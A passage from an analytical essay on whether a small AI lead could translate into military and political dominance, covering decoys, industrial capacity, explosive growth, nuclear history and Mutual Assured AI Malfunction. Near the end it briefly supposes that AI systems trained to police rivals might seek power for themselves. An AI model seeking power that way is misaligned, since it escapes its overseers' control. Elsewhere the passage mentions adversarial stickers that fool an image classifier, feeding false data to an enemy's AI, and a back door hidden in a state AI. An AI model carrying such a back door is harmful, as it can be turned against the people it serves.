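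But this result is about the worst case. Finding the shortest delivery route through many towns is also NP-hard, yet ordinary software finds routes within a few percent of the shortest. Lin makes a similar point about sensors, that real battles may be much easier than the worst case and a nearly optimal answer may be good enough. For instance, if the 20 vehicles are kilometres apart, the software can immediately reject almost all the groupings.

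Hiders can try to create hard cases, perhaps by driving decoys and launchers close together. Fast approximate methods also depend on assumptions, such as how vehicles usually move, and Geist and Blumenthal expect fog of war machines to exploit these assumptions. To exploit them reliably, the hider would need to know which ones the enemy's software makes.

Missing information is a better reason to doubt that the battlefield will become transparent. If a decoy looks exactly like a launcher to every sensor, even a computer that matched all the detections perfectly could not identify the real one. The attacker would need a new kind of sensor rather than a better model.

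### Kosovo, 1999

NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia shows how well an army can hide without AI. Serbian forces in Kosovo scattered, parked under trees and in villages, and put out decoys. A pilot writing for NDU Press (2019) recalls that the decoys multiplied as the war went on. Estimates of the damage to tanks and self-propelled guns varied enormously:

| Source | Number |
|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 hit |
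| NATO, September 1999 | 93 hit |
| Wrecks that NATO's inspectors found | 26 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 hit |
| Serbian military | 13 lost |
| Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations | 9 fewer tanks in the whole country |

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), by a former consultant to the Air Force on the campaign, defends NATO's figure. It argues that the Serbs used about a hundred heavy transporters to remove tanks before the inspectors arrived. The RAND study *Disjointed War* doubts that many wrecks were removed, because the Serbs had few heavy transporters and the inspectors found no drag marks. It concludes that the damage was fairly modest. That seems more likely, although Yugoslavia's own declarations are weak evidence.

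Decoys were probably not the main reason. Of the 1,102 strikes that NATO confirmed, only 25 hit decoys, though the hundreds of reported hits it couldn't confirm may include more. Clouds covered at least half the sky 72 percent of the time. Pilots usually flew high to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and they had to identify each target positively to protect civilians. Better sensors could solve some of these problems.

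Hiding was also relatively easy because no strong army was attacking on the ground. A force that has to stop an invasion must eventually move and shoot. One American admiral thought the air strikes became effective after Kosovar Albanian guerrillas launched an offensive, but a later search of the area where the guerrillas had fought found no destroyed equipment.

### Decoys in Ukraine

In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. Within a few weeks the decoys had drawn at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles, according to an anonymous Ukrainian official quoted by The Washington Post and cited by The Kyiv Independent (2022). Army Recognition's *Ukrainian army reactivates World War 2 trick to deceive Russian drones* reports that all 16 real launchers were still working, although Russia claimed to have disabled more than the United States had sent.

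Russia has made similar claims about Patriot systems. By May 2025 it said it had destroyed at least five, and it later claimed as many as five more. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and was still using Patriots. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* attributes these claims to decoys, but propaganda and honest mistakes could also explain them. The cruise missiles are better evidence that decoys work, because Russia did fire them at something.

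Many Ukrainian decoys are made of painted wood and broken equipment. They don't have to be perfect, because jamming and air defences force Russia to rely on cheap drones with blurry video. Ukrainian crews stay near the fakes, move them around and tend to them after a strike. Even if Russia later recognises a decoy, the real battery has had time to fire or move.

Attackers use decoys as well. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 5,131 Shahed-type drones launched that month, of which 2,066 (40 percent) were decoys. If defenders can't tell them apart, about two of every five interceptions are wasted on decoys. *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* (Kyiv Post) reports that Russia has also put dummy air-to-air missiles on some Shaheds, making them look like especially important targets.

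### Fooling image recognition

Software can make mistakes that people wouldn't. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their image-recognition program misclassified it as a speed-limit sign in about 85 percent of the frames. Layton (2021), in *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, writes that AI in general is excellent at finding objects in a cluttered scene but easy to fool.

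Both works predate today's models. Eykholt's team designed the stickers to fool one small program whose inner workings they knew. Current models can use the whole scene, so they would probably still recognise a stop sign from its red octagonal shape and its position at a junction. The 85 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how the best current software would perform. But a small drone may have to run a much simpler program, and armed forces don't publish how often camouflage fools their own systems. False context, such as a crew working beside a wooden radar, can also mislead a model that relies on context.

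Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that China's military trains troops to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data into an opponent's AI.

### When both sides have more of everything

AI could also let both sides field many more drones, decoys and interceptors. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies what happens when attacker and defender grow in proportion. In its models of invasions and of the search for software flaws, growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

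Imagine a border with ten crossing points, each with room for 1,000 soldiers from each side. The attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can. The last column gives the attacker a 10 percent edge, so that it loses only 1.8 soldiers per defender:

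| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who get through | With a 10% edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 800 | 820 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 1,280 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 1,200 | 1,380 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 800 | 1,120 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 6,000 | 600 | 0 | 0 |

Small armies leave gaps that an attacker can exploit, while large ones fill the whole front. The 10 percent edge barely matters when the armies are small. With 5,000 soldiers on each side, it lets an attack break through that would otherwise fail completely, but the defender can cancel the edge with about 560 more troops.

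Missile defence doesn't follow this pattern. If a defender fires two interceptors at each missile and each has a 70 percent chance of hitting, 9 percent of the missiles get through. That is about one missile in an attack by ten and 90 in an attack by a thousand, even though the defender fires a hundred times as many interceptors in the larger attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever surround a ship with a solid wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

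Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several enemies in turn. If they could fill the air around a target, growth would eventually favour the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain.

Ukraine's recent experience fits the earlier stage, in which growth helps the attacker. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, counts about 56,700 Russian air attacks in 2025, up from 13,300 in 2024. Ukraine's interception rate for long-range drones fell from 98 percent in February to as low as 80 percent in October, so the share getting through rose as much as tenfold. But Russia had been launching fewer of these drones since August, so the size of the attacks alone can't explain the drop. Decoys and changes to the drones may have contributed.

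### A leader in deception

A country with better AI may also be better at deceiving its enemy. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of Geist's book, notes that the techniques that might find hidden submarines are also the best tools for defeating that search. In the launcher example, suppose the leader's software mistakes 10 percent of the rival's decoys for launchers, while the rival's software mistakes 40 percent of the leader's. For a 90 percent chance of a kill, the leader fires 1.8 missiles on average and the rival fires 4.5.

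Deception could also make a surprise attack possible. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the Allies' false signals before the Normandy landings forced Germany to guard more of the coast. In the border example with 5,000 soldiers a side and no edge, nobody gets through. If the attacker makes the defender guard 20 points instead of ten, each has only 250 defenders, and 2,500 attackers get through.

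This is a good reason to doubt that deception always protects the weaker side, but it is less convincing when the stronger side's AI lead is a few months. A rival doesn't need the newest model to build decoy launchers out of wood, and it can test its camouflage against any model it can buy or download. An attacker planning a nuclear first strike would also have to see through nearly every disguise.

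The leader's armed forces also might not use the deception tools they have. American Patriot batteries have no decoys of their own, according to the Modern War Institute, and generally need approval from a division or corps commander to use them. Ukrainian brigades, and sometimes individual batteries, run their own decoys.

Geist and Blumenthal expect that countries will no longer be able to judge whether attack or defence has the advantage. A government that has counted 200 enemy launchers might not know whether 150 are fake, or whether another 50 are hidden. That uncertainty could make a cautious leader less willing to attack, but a confident one might trust the sensor data and start a war.

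## Industrial capacity and the replacement of losses

Hiding and decoys can prolong a war, which favours the country that replaces its losses faster. In the attrition models, both sides fought only with what they had on the first day. Once factories can send new drones and missiles to the front, a country with better weapons can destroy more than it loses every month and still end up outnumbered, because its opponent builds replacements faster.

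Suppose Blue and Red each start with 1,000 drones. Blue builds 50 a month and Red builds 200, but Blue destroys three Red drones for each one it loses. If Blue loses 50 a month, it stays at 1,000. Red loses 150 and builds 200, so it has 1,600 after a year. Blue needs an exchange ratio of 4 to 1 just to keep the forces level.

Blue could also keep both fleets at a constant size by building and losing 67 drones a month at an exchange ratio of 3 to 1. Blue's exchange ratio multiplied by its output has to match Red's output, so a 10 percent increase in output helps as much as a 10 percent better exchange ratio. A small edge in either is far too little here, because under the square law a 10 percent higher kill rate gives an exchange ratio of only 1.43 to 1.

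The pace of the fighting matters too. The next table keeps the same factories and the same 3-to-1 ratio:

| Blue's losses per month | Red's losses per month | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | Blue stays at 1,000 and Red grows by 50 a month |
| 75 | 225 | Both shrink by 25 a month |
| 100 | 300 | Red has nothing left after 10 months, and Blue has 500 |
| 200 | 600 | Red has nothing left after 10 weeks or so, and Blue has 625 |

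Intense fighting uses up Red's drones faster than its factories can replace them. A country with better weapons should therefore try to force a short, violent war, and a country with bigger factories should try to avoid one. Red could withdraw and hide its drones until it had built more, which would be hard for Blue to prevent.

### What each side built in the Second World War

The economic historian Mark Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, gives these figures for combat aircraft, in thousands:

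| | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.9 | 54.1 | 74.1 |
| Soviet Union | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 |
| Britain | 17.7 | 21.2 | 22.7 |
| Germany | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 |
| Japan | 6.3 | 13.4 | 21.0 |
| Italy | 2.8 | 2.0 | – |

Over the three years the Allies built 2.6 combat aircraft and 4.7 tanks for every one the Axis built. They needed a large margin because the German and Japanese forces generally fought better. Harrison thinks those forces could have kept beating their opponents throughout the war if the numbers had been equal. In *Why the Rich Won* (2004), he adds that British and American troops often lost when they met Axis troops on equal terms.

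Leads in the quality of particular weapons did not last. In 1941 the Germans met Soviet tanks that were better than their own. By 1943 new German tanks were better than the existing Soviet ones, but the Soviet Union built 24,100 tanks and self-propelled guns that year, while Germany built 10,700.

Germany's most advanced weapons came late and in small numbers. It built more than 1,400 Me 262 jets, but fewer than 300 saw combat, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Messerschmitt Me 262A Schwalbe*. Most never reached a fighting unit because Allied attacks had wrecked the transport system, and many of those that did lacked fuel, spare parts or trained pilots. The Type XXI submarine could travel faster underwater than on the surface. Germany planned 1,170 and completed 118, but only two set out on combat patrols before the surrender, and neither sank a ship. Germany also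 built up to about 6,000 ballistic missiles when the Allies had none, and used them mainly against civilians.

The atomic bomb is the main exception, since a large enough jump in quality evidently doesn't need numbers. The United States made four bombs, tested one and dropped two on Japan, which surrendered within days. Someone who expects AI to produce a comparable weapon has little reason to worry about aircraft output. But the bomb took an industrial programme that employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and it was a much bigger advance than a few months of ordinary progress would bring.

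### When a bigger industry doesn't help

In Harrison's account, economic strength began to count in both world wars only after the first offensives had failed, at the Marne in 1914 and outside Moscow in 1941. Germany and Japan both planned for quick victories, and until 1941 those plans often worked. France had a large arms industry in 1940 and lost in six weeks. If a surprise attack settles a war within days, only the weapons already in service matter.

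A country can also lose its output before it gets to the front. The historian Phillips Payson O’Brien, in *How the war was won*, argues that this is how the Allies beat Germany and Japan. He describes three stages of destruction:

1. **Before production.** Attacks on ships and railways kept raw materials from the factories.
2. **During production.** Bombers hit the factories themselves, usually less accurately than their commanders had hoped.
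3. **On the way to the front.** Aircraft crashed or broke down because Germany and Japan had cut pilot training to save fuel, built new factories in a hurry and run short of parts.

According to O'Brien, the Axis eventually lost as many aircraft on the way to the front as in direct combat. Japan at times lost twice as many aircraft outside combat as in it. Such losses help explain why Germany could triple its aircraft production between 1942 and 1944 and still lose control of the air.

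The famous land battles destroyed much less equipment than their reputation suggests. Kursk was one of the biggest tank battles in history, but O'Brien puts German tank losses there at about 0.2 percent of a year's arms output. The figure is so small partly because tanks were only 5 to 10 percent of that output. Measured against tank output alone, the losses were 2 to 4 percent of the year's total, or one to two weeks of production.

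In *World War II* (2015), a review of O'Brien's book, Harrison accepts much of this but thinks O'Brien goes too far. Germany lost 2,000 tanks and 800,000 men at Stalingrad, and factories couldn't replace the men. Ships and aircraft needed territory to operate from, and infantry had to take it. If the Soviet Union had collapsed, the war at sea and in the air would have become far harder. Harrison concludes that no single theatre decided the war.

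Harrison is more convincing about who won the war, because a count of lost equipment leaves out soldiers and land. But O'Brien's argument shows why factory output is a poor measure of strength on its own. In the example with 1,000 drones a side, suppose Blue destroys a quarter of Red's new drones before they reach the front. Red then gains 150 a month instead of 200, and Blue holds the balance at 3 to 1. AI that was slightly better at finding supply trains, or at breaking into the software that schedules them, might achieve this more easily than AI that improved the drones. But Red can attack Blue's supplies too, and small workshops scattered across a country are harder to bomb than a few large aircraft plants.

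Weapons are also wasted if nobody can operate them properly. According to figures Harrison cites, accidents destroyed half of the combat aircraft the Soviet Union built during the war. Uncrewed aircraft would remove the pilot shortage, but they would still need fuel, spare parts, maintenance crews and working radio links.

### Shells, interceptors and shipyards

Wealth alone doesn't quickly give an army more ammunition. In early 2024 NATO officials estimated that Russia was making about 3 million artillery shells a year, while the United States and Europe, with economies many times larger, could make about 1.2 million a year for Ukraine. Ukraine made up for part of the shortage with drones, building around 2 million in 2024 by its government's count. Russia also expanded its drone production.

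Interceptors are much harder to replace. During the 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, American forces fired an estimated 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles near the end of their flight. The Pentagon was due to receive only 12 more that year. Even if it had received every interceptor the production line could make, about 96 a year, replacing those fired would have taken 12 to 19 months. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin, which makes them, agreed to raise capacity to 400 a year, but the next war with Iran began a month later, long before new production lines could open.

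In a war between the United States and China, ships would probably take the longest to replace. The US Navy's intelligence office estimated in 2023 that Chinese shipyards had about 232 times the capacity of American ones. Most of that capacity builds merchant ships, so the figure greatly overstates China's lead in warships. But a long war would give China time to convert some of its yards to building warships. The United States made a similar shift when it raised military spending from 2 percent of national income in 1940 to 42 percent in 1943.

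### Precise and affordable mass

Cheap drones could let a country with limited industry field a much larger force. Michael Horowitz coined the term "precise mass" for large numbers of cheap weapons that are as accurate as expensive missiles used to be. The related term "affordable mass" refers to their cost. RAND compares China's J-20 fighter with a robotic fighter that resembles the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. ScienceBlog reports an estimate that the J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as the robotic fighter.

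For the price of ten J-20s, a country could therefore buy 47 such drones. To beat them, the J-20s would each have to be more than 4.7 times as lethal as a drone under the linear law, and more than 22 times under the square law. A force can also store drones for years and test them occasionally, like missiles, whereas pilots have to keep flying.

How much an uncrewed aircraft saves depends on which crewed aircraft it is compared with. CSIS's *Updating Augustine’s Law* cites an official estimate of $25 million to $30 million for each of the uncrewed jets the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters. That is about a tenth of the original estimate for a next-generation crewed fighter, but roughly a third of the price of an F-35. A low price doesn't guarantee high output, because every drone may need an engine that only one factory makes.

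*Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop et al., 2026) argues that large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems could let the United States deter or defeat a rival with bigger forces. That is plausible if the rival keeps buying expensive crewed weapons. If China buys cheap drones too, its larger manufacturing industry becomes an advantage again.

### Turning an AI lead into an industrial one

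The strongest reply is that AI could build the factories. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone.

Today an economy can't simply manufacture more workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, and the extra workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

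*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* sets how strongly growth responds to size. Suppose Blue's economy is 10 percent larger than Red's, and they start out growing at 11 and 10 percent a year:

| Year | Blue | Red | Blue's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 9 | 110 | 10 | 11 to 1 |

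Blue's lead becomes overwhelming here, whereas it would stay at 1.1 to 1 with ordinary growth at equal rates. Almost all of the gap opens in the last year. Soon afterwards the formula gives Blue an infinite economy, so it can only describe growth until energy, materials or something else runs short.

Davidson raises several objections to his own argument. One is that countries that trade grow as one economy, so the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world combined. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but a country expecting its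 economy to at least double every year might accept a temporary loss.

Davidson thinks copying is the most serious problem, partly because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would compete to sell services to them. For example, a German factory might use American AI to build robots that then build more robots in Germany. He therefore thinks the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, perhaps by extending the current chip controls.

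A more confident critic, in the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, argued that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or maybe months. The critic reasoned that if AI made the leader's progress a hundred times as fast, human engineers elsewhere would still need months to take apart its robots, and their copies would be obsolete before they finished.

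Davidson replied that the followers would also have AI, possibly even the leader's, and that established companies would have bargaining power. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, could wait six months and work with the second-best AI developer instead. The critic thought that superhuman AI could get around ASML, for example by buying from its suppliers.

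Much of this disagreement is about how quickly factories and robots can reproduce themselves. A six-month lead multiplies the ratio of the leader's industrial capacity to its rival's by about 1.4 if factories and robots double every year, and by 64 if they double every month. In the drone example, yearly doubling would lower the exchange ratio Blue needs from 4:1 to 2.8:1, while monthly doubling would make Blue's output 16 times Red's.

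Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. He at first thought monthly doubling unlikely at that stage, but later called very fast growth more plausible if AI had already improved itself enormously. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. In a report, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy judged explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. Growth of 30 percent a year would be unprecedented, and a few tasks that machines couldn't do might limit growth.

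A lead of a few months is therefore enough only if factories multiply extremely fast. Otherwise, a country that starts with more factories could gain more from slightly worse AI. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and Davidson thinks China could produce more than half of world output if it led in AI and superintelligence required a massive industrial build-up.

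The critic also assumes that nobody attacks the leader or imposes a very strong embargo, but the leader's new factories and power stations would be large, fixed targets.

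## From military superiority to political victory

The fifth premise, that military superiority brings political victory, doesn't always hold. American forces drove the Taliban from power in about two months in 2001, but the Taliban had retaken Kabul by the time those forces left Afghanistan 20 years later.

### What the winner has to achieve

Andrew Lohn's report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a series of steps to victory that can fail at several points. A country has to develop better AI, deploy it, gain a specific competitive advantage from it, and have a plan for turning that advantage into victory despite the enemy's efforts to prevent this.

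Lohn considers eight types of competitive advantage, with examples from game theory, athletics, chess, cyber security and finance. He asks whether AI's contribution would be decisive, substantial, negligible or counterproductive. Military examples cover the same range. A slightly better missile defence can save a whole fleet, while slightly better decoy recognition saves a fraction of a missile. In 2003, automated Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen.

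Lohn expects AI to bring only a few decisive advantages, because enemies can take countermeasures and AI can't remove every bottleneck. He adds that the lead in AI may be too small and brief to produce many such advantages. Published models are only a few months apart, which supports his view, though an intelligence explosion could prove him wrong.

A plan for victory needs what strategists call a theory of victory, an explanation of why one's side will win. Lohn describes six, including cooperation (both sides gain), dominance (the stronger side imposes its will) and denial (the enemy can't achieve its goals). He says the United States has mainly pursued dominance in AI, while its chip controls are a form of denial.

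NSI's *U.S. Military Theories of Victory for a War with the People's Republic* (2024) summarises a separate list of five, which RAND researchers drew up for a war with China:

| Theory | Why the enemy stops fighting |
|---|---|
| Dominance | It is physically unable to continue |
| Denial | It concludes that it can't achieve its aim |
| Devaluing | It decides that winning would be worth less than it had thought |
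| Brinkmanship | It fears that the war will escalate into a catastrophe |
| Cost-imposition | The fighting costs it more than winning would be worth |

*Denial Is the Worst Except for All the Others* (Heim, Burdette and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024) recommends denial for a war over Taiwan. It warns against relying on cost-imposition because it is hard to find targets whose loss would persuade China to stop without provoking escalation.

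A small edge is more likely to be enough to stop an enemy from achieving its goal than to dominate it. Suppose China sends 100 ships to invade Taiwan and needs 60 to arrive. The defenders fire 200 missiles, each with a 20 percent chance of sinking a different ship. On average they sink 40, and the invasion just succeeds. If better AI raises the chance to 22 percent, they sink 44 and the invasion fails, although most of China's armed forces are untouched. But China could offset this improvement by sending four more ships.

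The two wars with Iraq show how much the aim matters. In 1991 the coalition wanted to force Iraq out of Kuwait, and it did. In 2003 American-led forces took Baghdad in three weeks, but the United States failed to establish the kind of government it wanted. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that more military power would not have solved this problem. He doubts that AI propaganda would either, because no message can persuade people to act against their core interests. People who suspect that every conciliatory message comes from the enemy's AI may resist harder.

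An occupier with far better AI might not need to persuade anyone to accept its rule. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. The paper distinguishes two levels of superiority. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents in most disputes but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that fear. The paper compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The technological gap between the Spanish and the Aztecs was much wider than a few months of AI progress, and the Spanish were also helped by many thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic.

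Even a winner that could forcibly shut down every other AI programme might not stay in control. Amadori and colleagues doubt that it could be sure of its internal stability. For example, an engineer might have hidden a back door in the AI, and could then turn the country's greatest weapon against its government.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Yet during those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin.

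One explanation is that the United States had very few atomic bombs. It had two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. When the Berlin blockade began in June 1948, none of the 50 was assembled. A team of about 40 people needed more than two days to put one together, and only about 30 bombers could carry them. The Americans sent other bombers to Britain as a warning, but broke the blockade by flying in food and coal.

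Soviet conventional forces also help explain why the American nuclear monopoly didn't bring political victory. American planners estimated that the Soviet Union had 175 divisions, though many were far below full strength, and the United States had sent most of its wartime soldiers home. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But the committee didn't expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe, the Middle East and Asia. The Soviet Union could therefore respond to an attack by invading the allies that the United States most wanted to protect.

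American leaders also had moral and political reasons to hold back. President Truman told advisers in 1948 that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. But Hendrycks and colleagues note that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

The shortage of bombs and the threat to Western Europe are enough to explain why the United States didn't try to conquer the Soviet Union before 1949, so the effect of restraint in that period is hard to judge. The next few years provide better evidence. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,100 bombs, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower's government still rejected preventive war. Fear surely contributed to that decision, since Soviet bombs could already have destroyed European cities,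 but restraint probably did too.

The US nuclear monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, though nobody can prove that the Soviet Union would otherwise have attacked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how the United States tried to lock in its advantage by building more weapons. The United States stayed ahead through the 1950s but had lost much of its advantage by the early 1960s.

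Someone who expects AI to bring domination could reply that the American nuclear monopoly ended just as bomb production was taking off. The stockpile more than tripled in the monopoly's last year, to about 170. If the monopoly had lasted until 1953, the United States could have threatened the Soviet Union with over a thousand bombs without fearing any in return. This is a fair objection, but it implies that the leader has to mass-produce a new weapon before the rival catches up, and a lead of a few months may be too short for that.

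Weisiger doubts that even a future nuclear monopoly would settle everyday disputes, let alone bring domination, because nuclear powers have often struggled in wars against countries without nuclear weapons.

### Why a rival might attack first

The expectation of a decisive advantage can cause a war even if the advantage never arrives. A lagging country that expects the leader to gain one has reason to attack the leader's AI programme instead of waiting, as in the two-country example from Pruet and colleagues.

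Invented numbers show where the choice changes. Suppose gradual decline would cost the laggard 10 points and domination by the leader would cost it 100. An attack costs 40 points in retaliation and lost trade. If it works, the laggard loses nothing more, and if it fails, the laggard also suffers whatever it would have suffered by waiting:

| Laggard's estimate of the chance of a decisive jump | Expected loss from waiting | Loss from an attack that is sure to work | Expected loss from an attack that works half the time |
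|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 40 | 45 |
| 20% | 28 | 40 | 54 |
| 50% | 55 | 40 | 68 |
| 90% | 91 | 40 | 86 |

If the laggard is sure an attack will work, it should attack when it thinks the chance of a jump is above one third. If the attack has only an even chance of working, that threshold rises to 78 percent. Pruet and colleagues add that a country is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond to a new threat, so this belief could keep the peace even if it is false.

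Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival's AI programme. Many policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyber attacks might not destroy the programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, since the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

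The nuclear record supports both views. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, but didn't. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so attacking them was much less dangerous than a Chinese attack on American data centres would be.

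China would also have to expect something close to ruin. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. A small, stable lead should therefore worry China much less than a fast-growing one. But China can't see America's private models, so it might mistake one for the other.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

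Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could prevent domination without a war. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), no country makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might secretly degrade a training run (the process that produces a new model), attack the computers in a data centre or, at the extreme, bomb the building. They have reason to do this whether they expect the bid to succeed or to end with nobody in control of the AI.

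Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotage is relatively easy, so MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position. To keep that position stable, they propose that governments state in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

Despite its similar name, MAIM poses a much weaker threat than mutual assured destruction. Suppose a leader would gain 100 points from dominance and lose 60 if rivals wrecked its project. If rivals have a 70 percent chance of noticing the project in time and a 70 percent chance of stopping it if they do, the project fails 49 percent of the time. The leader still expects to gain about 22 points, so it goes ahead. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 62.5 percent of the time to deter it. If the leader instead faced a loss of 10,000 points from nuclear retaliation, a 1 percent chance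 of that loss would deter it. MAIM therefore depends much more on detection and reliable sabotage than nuclear deterrence does.

Detection could be the harder part. Pruet and colleagues suggest that a small data centre might make important discoveries that an adversary can hardly observe from outside. There is also no obvious moment when ordinary progress becomes a bid for dominance, especially if a country gets ahead through many small improvements. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that setting thresholds and monitoring rival projects are among the problems with no purely technical solution.

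Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that MAIM could escalate to nuclear war, for example because someone in the chain of command misses an order to hold back. They also expect MAIM to be temporary, because better chips and methods keep changing what a rival has to stop. But an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and a temporary arrangement could still buy time for a treaty.

A longer period of deterrence might have its own danger if countries trained AI systems to favour their own side and police the other, because such systems might be more likely to seek power for themselves. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that countries would train their AI to serve national interests anyway, so it is unclear how much MAIM would add to this risk.

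Sabotage might also become routine. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Suppose each country's economy grows by 4 percent if they cooperate and 1 percent if they sabotage each other. If only one commits sabotage, its economy grows by 5 percent and the other's doesn't grow. Each country then gains a percentage point of growth by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Root finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome when the game is played once, although cooperation would bring the most combined growth.

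Countries that expect to keep dealing with each other have more reason to cooperate, because a country that commits sabotage gains one point this year but could lose three points in every later year. The prospect of a decisive advantage weakens that reason, because a country that expects to dominate its rival next year has little to fear from later retaliation.

### How the leader could reassure its rival

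The leader could also try to make its rivals less afraid. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. But China would have to believe that the United States would keep its promises when it no longer needed to.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such promises believable. The paper defines restraint as deciding not to threaten another country's survival, even with AI that would make it easy. It identifies two main difficulties. First, a penalty that seems large today may look trivial to a country that has become enormously powerful. Second, a government that is sincere now may change its mind, or lose an election to people who want something else.

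They consider four kinds of costly signal:

| Signal | How it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise that would damage the country's reputation if it broke it | A dominant country may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Money the leader spends now, whatever it does later | An aggressive leader would spend it too, to avoid an attack |
| Instalment cost | Spending that continues later, whatever the leader does | An aggressive leader would accept this as well |
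| Reducible cost | Assets the leader gives up now and recovers by keeping its promise | Domination may be worth more than the assets |

Several of their proposals would need no new technology. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. The president could appoint military leaders with a record of restraint. Congress could demand more information about secret AI weapons programmes and a say before any first strike, but it would need to word these requirements carefully. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. That definition could exclude a first strike by AI weapons, which might involve no soldiers and end in an hour.

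Other ideas are more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. It could build "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. It could also set up some of its own key assets to be destroyed or locked automatically if it struck first. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

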